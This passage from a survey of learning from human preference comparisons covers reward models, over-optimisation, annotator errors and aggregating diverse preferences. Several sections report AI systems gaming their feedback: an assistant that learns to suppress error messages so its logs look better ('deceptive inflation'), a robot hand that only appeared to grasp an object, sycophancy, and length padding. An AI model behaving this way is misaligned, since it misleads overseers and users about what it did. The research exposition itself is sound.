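Here Φ is the score learned from the model's choices, and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later rewards. If a step towards the door handle raises Φ from 2 to 5, the robot gains about 3, and it loses about 3 when it steps back. Moving back and forth earns nothing, so the bonus can't create the loops seen with TAMER-style feedback, and it doesn't change which policy is best. In a simulated door-opening task, the researchers replaced the vision-language model with a program whose labels had a fixed accuracy. Even when every label was wrong, the robot learned to open the door and did better than with the true reward alone. This protection depends on a reliable signal of success, which many tasks lack.

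Another approach is to train better judges. *VLP* (2025) trains a model specifically to compare two videos of a robot, given an instruction, and *Robometer* (2026) builds a general reward model for robots from comparisons of trajectories. According to *Beyond Pixels* (2026), models trained on large collections of robot data give more accurate scores than general-purpose models, but can fail when a scene's appearance changes but its meaning doesn't.

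People can also check some of the models' judgments. *Preference VLM* (2025) combines a vision-language model's rough judgments of trajectories with human answers to selected questions. Liu, Shi and Sun describe recent statistical work on using a small number of human labels to correct plentiful but biased machine labels. Simply mixing the two may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues found that this did no better than human labels alone. They recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

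## 2017–2026: what people's choices get wrong, and what training does with the errors

Researchers check machine labels against human judgments, but people also make mistakes, and training can make the effects worse. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the method's faults by where they arise. The feedback may be wrong, for example because an annotator missed an error. Training on correct feedback may still produce an inaccurate reward model. Even with accurate rewards, the policy may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with high reward during training.

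Casper and colleagues also separate faults that better practice could fix from faults that would require a different method. Carelessness is fixable because developers can change how they pay annotators, who often earn a fixed amount per answer and so have a reason to hurry. But some work is too hard for people to judge however long they take. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a language model.

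### What annotators can't see

In 2017, a simulated robot hand fooled OpenAI's annotators because it was between the camera and an object, which made it look as if it was holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. They could do this only because they had noticed the error themselves.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed mathematically what happens when annotators see only part of what a system did. In their main example, an AI assistant installs two programs and the annotator reads only the log. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the second installation fails and the assistant has hidden the error, the log looks the same as if the assistant had never tried to install the second program.

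Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −7, because the user doesn't know that anything needs repair. The annotator sees no message about the second installation. She thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the assistant didn't try and a 20 per cent chance that it hid a failure. To her, the log is worth

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−7) = −1.4

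She therefore prefers it to a log with an error message, which is worth −5, and training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Training would avoid this only if she thought a hidden failure was more than 71 per cent likely whenever she saw a log without an error message.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy looks better than the best policy because it makes people overestimate its results more. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the annotator tends to assume that no message means no attempt, the assistant learns to produce long, detailed logs that she would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

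They assumed that the same events always produce the same log, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using the value they expect given what they saw. Under these assumptions, they proved that if the policy that looks best to people isn't truly the best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. More comparisons don't help, and direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

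One remedy is to include the annotator's beliefs in the formula. The program then looks for rewards that would explain her choices given what she thought had happened. Lang and colleagues tried this with an artificial annotator in four versions of the two examples. The standard method found the best policy in none of them. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. The corrected method failed in a version with hidden errors, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the program can't learn from the annotator's choices that she values the two differently. The correction also requires knowing what each annotator believes, which is unrealistic outside small examples. Lang and colleagues suggest combining judgments of partial records, which are easy to collect, with a few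 judgments of everything that happened, which are harder to collect.

### Longer answers and flattering ones

Even annotators who can see everything can respond to the wrong feature. Language models usually write longer answers after training on comparisons. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward was due to length alone. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three data sets using proximal policy optimisation, sorted the answers into groups of similar length, and checked how much the reward had risen within each group.

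They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. The table's win rates show how often a panel of language models preferred each trained model to its starting model.

| | General questions (WebGPT) | Technical questions (Stack Exchange) | Dialogue (RLCD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the comparisons | Annotators | Readers' upvotes | Answers that a model wrote to be good or bad |
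| Longer answer won | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Average length before and after training, in word pieces | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length reward did about as well as the reward models, although it contained no information about what the answers said. The judging models may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. For general questions, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than training on length did, but they won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to add detail instead. Without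 the penalty, the length reward's win rate fell to 53 per cent for general questions and 51 per cent for dialogue.

Annotators' choices explain only a small part of the reward model's preference for longer answers. For general questions, they chose the longer answer just 56 per cent of the time, which may partly reflect that longer answers contain more. Yet the correlation between the reward model's scores and length was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the scores followed length exactly. The researchers tracked individual pairs during training and found that the reward model learned little from most of them. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including when this was wrong. Because length is easy to learn, the reward model came to measure mainly length, even though the data favoured longer answers only slightly.

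None of the corrections they tried worked everywhere. Penalising length or leaving out long answers often stopped the reward from improving at all. They also balanced the data by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well for technical questions, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them to those from standard training 57 per cent of the time. For general questions, the reward model trained on balanced data was right only 53 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. A milder correction added pairs in which the losing answer was written for a different question. This halved the correlation with length for general questions, and the policy's answers were 40 per cent shorter than those from standard training and about as good.

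Annotators may also reward answers that agree with them. Casper and colleagues report that models tend to repeat users' opinions back, which researchers call sycophancy, and that models trained with human feedback can sound confident when they are wrong. Models show some sycophancy before this training too, and in 2023 it was unclear how much the training added. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

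### Close calls and hidden differences

When annotators split almost evenly between two answers, the Bradley–Terry model concludes that the answers are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that one may be much better in a way that few people notice, such as a fluent answer with a subtle error. He extends the formula to

log-odds of choosing A = η + β (R_A − R_B)

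Here R is how good the annotator would find each answer after careful thought. The attention β measures how much of the difference in R she notices, and η covers habits such as picking whichever answer comes first. With η at 0, if A's R is 0.2 higher than the other answer's and β is 1 (full attention), she chooses A 55 per cent of the time. A difference of 4 with β at 0.05 gives the same result, so we can't tell the two cases apart from her choices alone.

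If attention is equally low for every pair, the reward model's scores shrink but stay in the right order. If attention varies between pairs, the order can change. In Xing's example, A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is last, and the majority is right about every pair. But people notice the difference between B and C far more easily than the other two differences. In one of the paper's settings, they prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent, and B to C 88 per cent. If all pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, and collecting more comparisons would not change this.

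The number of answers needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/β², so if annotators are half as attentive (half the β), they must be asked four times as often. It may be cheaper to help annotators notice differences than to hire more of them. They need this help even when robots choose questions by information gain, because that method avoids near-identical trajectories but not pairs whose differences are easy to miss.

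The evidence from real choices is thinner. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. No set of scores could fully explain the win rates between 32 models, and the misfit was larger than chance would produce (p = 0.008). But the misfit was tiny, 0.0034 bits per vote, and became weaker when he counted ties as half a win for each model. It could also have arisen because different people voted on different questions.

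Xing suggests recording how long annotators take. In an older experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself gave almost none. This only partly supports Xing's suggestion, because the task included nothing like a large difference that most people overlook.

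### Which faults come from comparing

Most of these faults would also affect ratings. An annotator rating the logs from 1 to 10 would rate the hidden error higher than the visible one. On Stack Exchange, readers voted on individual answers and the researchers formed the pairs afterwards, but longer answers won more often there too. The clicks that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's flattery were also ratings.

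Casper and colleagues give an example of a fault that comes from comparison itself. People always value option A at 1. Option B is worth 10, but they recognise this only 40 per cent of the time and otherwise value it at 0. Average ratings would be 1 for A and 4 for B, so B would come out ahead. In comparisons, A wins 60 per cent of the time, because a win by 9 counts no more than a win by 1. Comparisons therefore favour options that people usually rate a little higher over options that they occasionally rate much higher. A slider that records the strength of each preference would help.

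### When the score rises and the quality falls

Training a policy against a reward model tends to select whatever the model overrates. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of a high-scoring answer's apparent advantage is then due to error. Picking higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but only by half as much as the scores suggest. The Atari agents trained on frozen reward models, however, got worse as their reward-model scores rose, so random error alone cannot explain their decline.

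In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's reward model in place of human annotators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 per cent of the pairs and optimised policies against them. They treated the gold model's score as the true quality and could check it at every stage.

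They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases true quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. The true quality R followed

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

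reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

where α sets how fast quality rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest true quality, 1.25, at d = 2.5. By d = 4 the quality has dropped to 0.8, the same as at d = 1. Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it successfully with up to 60,000.

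Using larger reward models or more comparisons raised the peak and made the later fall less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many helped substantially. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same amount of drift, contrary to the expectation that a more capable model would exploit errors sooner.

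The drift penalty was less useful than its wide adoption suggests. It made the policy stop changing earlier but didn't improve true quality at any given amount of drift. A developer could have achieved the same by stopping training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning drifts much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a safe amount of drift for one method is a poor guide to a safe amount for the other.

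### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence the developer allows, the greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly like

√( min{ log M, K } )

Collecting more comparisons is like searching a larger pool of job candidates, because comparisons provide information only about the answers they cover. If candidates' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is only somewhat better than the best of 100, because exceptional candidates are rare. The policy also has to drift enough to concentrate on the best answers. If the drift K is smaller than log M, where M is the number of comparisons, the policy leaves some of the information unused. If K is larger,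 the policy starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

By this rule, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With accurate labels, the rule explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the highest true quality. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. Growth in proportion to log M fitted the results for the smallest reward model almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that returns diminish quickly. The pattern also held when random errors changed a third of the labels.

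The researchers didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted existing answers from a fixed model, which had also written all the answers in the comparisons. So the rule doesn't cover a developer who keeps collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers.

Casper and colleagues describe such fresh feedback as the usual remedy for over-optimisation, although collecting it too often wastes annotators' answers. Fresh feedback is better at correcting reward-model scores that are too high than scores that are too low. If the reward model wrongly gives jokes a low score, the policy stops producing them, and annotators never get to say that they like them.

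Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. According to Aouad and colleagues, later work found that such ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. They help less when every model has learned the same mistake from the same comparisons, such as a preference for longer answers, because the models then agree on the answers they misjudge. Aouad and colleagues also report that later work found quality rising and then falling with methods that have no reward model.

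The experiments with gold models also leave out the annotators' mistakes, since they treat the gold model's scores as true quality. If a gold model gave a high score to a hand that was only in front of an object, the trick would appear on the curve as an improvement. Developers usually test a finished policy by asking people to judge it, and Casper and colleagues note that these people are likely to miss the same things the annotators did.

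## 2020–2026: what a set of comparisons cannot determine

Even if annotators notice everything, never rush and answer as many questions as a developer likes, their answers can still fit several reward functions that imply different behavior for the machine.

### Different rewards that fit the same answers

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions are consistent with unlimited data of various kinds. They call a reward function partially identifiable if the data narrow it down to a set of functions instead of a single one.

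One reward function might give the robot arm 10 points for fetching the spoon and none for anything else. Another might give it 4 points for getting halfway, subtract them if it goes no further, and add 6 for fetching the spoon. Every complete attempt earns the same total under both, so people's comparisons of complete attempts can't reveal which function matches their preferences. This ambiguity is harmless because the partial credit, like the step bonuses in reward shaping, doesn't change which policy is best.

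Comparisons of short clips can distinguish the two reward functions if people judge a clip by adding up its rewards, since a clip of the first half is worth 0 under one function and 4 under the other. If people judge by regret, short clips don't help either, because each action has the same advantage under both functions.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, comparisons of complete attempts leave only two parts of the reward undetermined, partial credit of this kind and the reward for steps that the robot can never take from its starting positions. The second becomes dangerous when the robot moves to a new setting where it can take those steps. For example, if it trained in a kitchen without a gas flame, the learned reward for reaching across a flame is arbitrary.

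Demonstrations determine the reward less precisely than comparisons do. When an action has several possible outcomes, a demonstrator's choices reveal only the average reward over those outcomes. The learned reward can then fail in a new environment where the same outcomes have different probabilities. People who compare attempts can judge each outcome separately.

Annotators who never make mistakes also tell us less about their preferences than those who do, because their answers give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, as with Thurstone's handwriting specimens. Suppose someone always prefers a quick fetch to a slow one, and a slow one to a dropped spoon. Scores of 10, 8 and 0 fit her answers, and so do 10, 2 and 0. The robot always succeeds when it moves slowly but drops the spoon half the time when it moves quickly. Moving quickly is worth 5 on average under both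 sets of scores, but moving slowly is worth 8 under the first and 2 under the second, so the best policy depends on the score for a slow fetch, which her answers don't determine.

Questions about gambles would reveal how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another. For example, she could say whether she would rather have a slow fetch for certain or a coin toss between a quick fetch and a dropped spoon. Her mistakes in ordinary comparisons would also reveal it, but Skalse and colleagues warn that this relies heavily on the mistakes having exactly the form that the formula assumes.

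### A small gain for many, a large loss for some

A more serious problem is that pooling comparisons from people who want different things can give the higher score to the answer that is worse on average. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit for 60 per cent of people and worse by 5 units for the other 40 per cent. Choosing A over B then has an average effect of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. But A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.41 higher than B.

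If the 40 per cent lost only 1 each, A would be better on average by 0.2, but the comparisons would be exactly the same, so no calculation from them could tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the general result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for annotators who always pick what they prefer. For any rule that turns comparisons into scores, there is some population for which the resulting ranking differs from the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

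They call the missing information hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who is answering. Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the chatbot is trained on everyone's choices, it learns to leave the grant out. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students miss information they need to work out how to afford college.

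### An election that nobody announced

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when there are more than two options, standard preference learning ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The result assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each option any score.

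The rule can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. The table shows a made-up population in which 60 per cent of people value A highly and 40 per cent don't want it at all.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60 per cent | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to the 40 per cent | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Comparisons won | 60% against B, 60% against C | 40% against A, 100% against C | 40% against A, 0% against B |
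| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The reward model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to B and A is worth far more on average. If annotators had never seen C, which everyone likes less than B, A would have come first. In Xing's example of inattentive annotators, the second-best answer got the top score for the same reason.

Voters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the 60 per cent falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40 per cent, C's would rise to 50, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who care about the result therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

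The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, for instance a bell curve of the same width. It also gives little weight to strong feelings, which can be an advantage because a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences might be dangerous.

### How much average value can be lost

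Real annotators make mistakes, which carry some information about how strongly they prefer one answer to another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much this information helps. They assumed that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with those values multiplied by a constant β. People pick the answer they prefer more reliably when β is larger.

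Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a training method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means people may get half the average value they could have had.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20 per cent of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while 80 per cent value A at 0 and B at 0.1. On average, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.08. If β is 5, the first group picks A 99 per cent of the time and the second group picks it 38 per cent of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of all comparisons. The data show a tie, even though A is worth 2.5 times as much as B on average. If there are many answers like B, the data cannot identify A as the best one.

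The comparisons hide A's advantage because nobody can choose an answer more than 100 per cent of the time, however much she wants it. Gölz and colleagues proved that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10.

The usual procedure with a reward model has a higher worst case, which can grow exponentially with β when the policy's drift is limited. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but can misjudge the two answers the policy has to choose between. In this analysis, direct preference optimisation has the same weakness. These results come from populations constructed to make the methods fail, so they don't show how much is lost in a typical case.

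### Preferences that run in a circle

A group can have circular preferences even if each member has a clear ranking. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts that each answer in a pair has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, as if nobody had a preference.

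When people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, training finds the version of the model whose predictions are closest to people's real choice probabilities (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Closeness is measured by KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

In the circle, the developer's choice of how often to show each pair decides which option the model ranks first. If annotators compare A with B and B with C many times, but hardly ever compare C with A, the model puts A ahead of B by 0.69 and B ahead of C by the same amount. It then predicts that A beats C 80 per cent of the time, although C actually wins two times in three. If the rare pair were A and B instead, B would come first. Collecting more answers in the same proportions does not change the ranking.

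Pukdee and colleagues also describe data that the Bradley–Terry model always fits. For each prompt, the preferred answer comes from one source and the rejected answer independently from another, as when a developer generates good and bad answers with separate models. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the good source's probability of writing it divided by the bad source's. If those probabilities are 30 and 10 per cent, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The fit is perfect, but the score measures only what distinguishes the two sources. If the good source also writes longer answers, longer answers will tend to score higher.

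### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed to detect hidden context by learning a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model predicts an average score μ and a spread s, and the probability that people prefer A to B is

F( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where F(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An answer that some annotators like and others reject gets a wide spread. Another version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

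They tested both on Anthropic's comparisons. Annotators had judged half of these for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the data given to the models didn't show which half a comparison came from. They then gave each model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also tested a cautious scoring method that uses the score at the bottom 1 per cent of an answer's range.

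| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several possible scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several possible scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

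Learning a spread of scores did not improve results by itself; the gain came entirely from the cautious scoring. The models did detect that the data were mixed. In the first version, the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77 per cent for harmlessness, but only 53 per cent for the two together. The test covers only the reward models' choices between given responses, so it does not show that a chatbot trained on them would resist jailbreaks.

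Caution suits this case because one of the two standards is harm. The same rule would lower the score of any answer that a minority dislikes if it were applied to opinions or taste. A spread also can't recover how strongly people feel. People who lose 5 make the same choices as people who lose 1, so the model learns the same spread for both.

### A policy that no rival beats

Kaufmann and colleagues describe a line of work that stops giving each answer a single score, because no formula based on score differences can represent circular preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the best-known example, trains a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer and can therefore represent such preferences. It then looks for a policy that no permitted rival can beat more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each submit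 an answer and the preferred answer wins.

Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 90 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent. A reward model ranks B first because B beats C so often, and without a drift penalty the policy would always answer B. A policy that always answered A would beat it 60 per cent of the time. The Nash policy answers A two times in three, and B and C one time in six each. It wins exactly half its comparisons against each answer, so no mixture of the three can win more than half the time against it.

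Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a way to do this with a single policy. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt's reward is the share of the other attempts it beats. On a set of continuous control tasks, this method learned significantly more efficiently than methods with a reward model.

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that the Nash policy is chosen to do well against the worst possible opponent, which may not be the right goal for a model that writes answers. In the example, the policy answers C one time in six, although people prefer B to C nine times in ten. It does so because people prefer C to A, and an opponent could answer A.

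They suggest improving answers step by step. A program starts with an answer x from the reference model and replaces it with an answer y, chosen with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) exp(U(x, y))

where U(x, y) is higher the more people prefer y to x. It repeats this until the share of each answer settles. If U is the logarithm of the odds and the reference model gives all three answers equally often, the weights from A are 1 for keeping A, 0.67 for B and 1.5 for C. The program therefore moves from A to C 47 per cent of the time.

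The table shows each method's result in this example. The methods in the first two rows use a drift penalty with a weight of 1, and Nash learning uses the same U as the Markov chain.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 31% | 48% | 21% |
| Nash learning | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| Markov chain | 37% | 42% | 21% |

Both alternatives shift some probability from B to A, but the differences are modest even in a strongly circular case. Koriyama and Liang proved that when the circular part of people's preferences is small, both methods stay close to the policy from a suitable reward model and make nearly the same correction to it. The first round of either method amounts to ordinary training on a reward, and the second already includes most of the correction, so a developer could stop after two rounds.

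Neither alternative can recover how much people care. If the only answers are A and B, and 60 per cent of people prefer A, a Nash policy without a drift penalty always answers A, however much the other 40 per cent lose. Still, it wins at least half its comparisons against any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value, so its own average can't be too much lower. Gölz and colleagues showed that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable minimum, whichever pairs people compare and however tightly the developer limits drift.

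### Different answers for different groups

Suppose half of all users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half value A at 0 and B at 1. Any policy that treats all users the same gives an average value of 0.5, while a policy that depends on which half a user belongs to can reach 1. A household robot with one owner avoids most of this problem, but a company that sells one chatbot to everyone would have to use what it knows about each user to avoid it.

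Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method for users who belong to several groups, such as parents who also work from home. It keeps a separate mixture of answers for each group and serves each user a blend of the mixtures for her groups. After a user makes a comparison, it updates the mixtures for all her groups. With enough comparisons, the method guarantees every group the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved possible. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the drift limit allows the policy to serve it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

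Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each person in the training data, a program generated one comparison by picking the higher-rated coffee. The researchers evaluated the results on the ratings of people left out of training. They also had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 play 16 characters and rate six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The table shows the average distortion for whichever group fared worst.

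| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mixtures for groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Their method with one group for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

The advantage depends on the members of each group having similar tastes. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and they excluded that sample from the test. A company that guessed the groups without such data might gain less.

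### Whether one rough score is good enough

Developers who train a single reward model can argue that these problems are small in practice. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of new contractors almost as well as those of the contractors who supplied the training data. Swamy and colleagues state that circular preferences occur frequently when human judgments are combined, but Xing found only a tiny mismatch between a single set of scores and the votes on Chatbot Arena. If circular preferences are that weak, Koriyama and Liang's result suggests that replacing the reward model would change little.

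This evidence is fairly good on circular preferences, but it hardly bears on how strongly people feel. A Bradley–Terry model can predict a 60 to 40 split perfectly and still give a higher score to the answer that does more harm than good. Accuracy in predicting choices can't reveal this failure, because the choices don't record strength of feeling.

The coffee study is more relevant because its ratings record how much people liked each coffee, although two people may use the same scale differently. Both methods that gave everyone the same mixture raised the average value above random choice but lowered it for several groups, and the worst-off group would have been better off with no training. With the answers about the sky, training for everyone helped even the worst-off group, partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong and few of the simulated raters liked them best. Neither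 test included an ordinary reward model, but the contrast suggests that a common score works well for removing answers that nearly everyone dislikes and is riskier where people's tastes differ.

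## 2022–2026: language models learn from more than a choice between two answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether water boils faster at high altitude. The first sentence of the answer is wrong (water takes longer to boil there), and the second is right (water boils at a lower temperature there). If an annotator prefers another answer, her choice doesn't show which sentence was wrong or how to correct it. If both answers make the same mistake, her choice may have nothing to do with that mistake.

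The annotator often knows these things, and since 2022 researchers have looked for ways to train language models on them.

### Comments and revisions

The most direct way is to ask her to write down what is wrong. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts:

1. A language model summarises a post.
2. A person comments on the summary.
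3. The model reads the post, the summary and the comment, and writes 20 revisions.
4. A program picks the revision whose meaning is closest to the comment.
5. The researchers fine-tune GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

The last step matters because users won't supply a comment with every request. The method needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those by Reddit users 51 per cent of the time, though the training used only 100 comments. When the model was trained on the first drafts instead of the revisions, they preferred its summaries 44 per cent of the time. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points, so the gap could be due to chance.

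The researchers had written these comments themselves. For *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), they hired annotators to give feedback on 5,000 posts' summaries. For each post, the same annotator described the most important fault in one summary, chose between two others and wrote an ideal summary. The researchers could then compare several kinds of feedback on the same posts. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each model's summaries to human-written ones.

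| Model | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the first drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on the annotators' own summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions | 31.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions, best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

In the last row, a reward model trained on the annotators' comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries. The figure in that row comes from a separate evaluation, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. The percentages are lower than in 2022 partly because the human summaries were better. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72 per cent of the time.

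Comparisons were therefore still useful alongside comments. Using the reward model to pick the best of 64 first drafts, without any comments, beat every model in the table except the last, which combined both kinds of feedback. However, picking from 64 drafts requires generating 64 times as much text per summary.

Revising without a comment accounted for much of the benefit. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the model's drafts 59 per cent of the time. Showing the model a comment raised this to 64 per cent, and picking the best of five revisions raised it to 69 per cent.

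To select a revision, Scheurer and colleagues asked a language model whether each one followed the comment. Its picks beat random ones 56 per cent of the time, while the 2022 method of matching meanings was no better than chance on the annotators' comments. Choosing the longest revision did best, at 65 per cent, so evaluators of summaries may also prefer longer ones.

### Marks on the faulty sentence

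The example of boiling water comes from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their annotators read an answer and marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, sentences with false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each type of error. The relevance model scores every clause +1 or −1, the factual model does the same for every sentence, and the completeness model gives the whole answer one score. The policy's total reward is

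0.3 Σ relevance + 0.5 Σ facts + 0.3 × completeness

minus the usual penalty for drift. The policy receives each part of the reward as soon as it has written the clause or sentence concerned. In the example, the false first sentence earns 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for facts, a total of −0.2, while the true second sentence earns 0.8. An ordinary reward model would give a single number at the end.

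Wu and colleagues first tested the effect of this timing on a task with only one type of error, toxic language. An automatic detector supplied the reward, either once for the whole text or after each sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. On the detector's toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.19, the model trained with one reward per text scored 0.13, and the model trained with a reward per sentence scored 0.08. These scores come from the same detector that supplied the rewards, but since it did so for both trained models, this doesn't obviously favour either.

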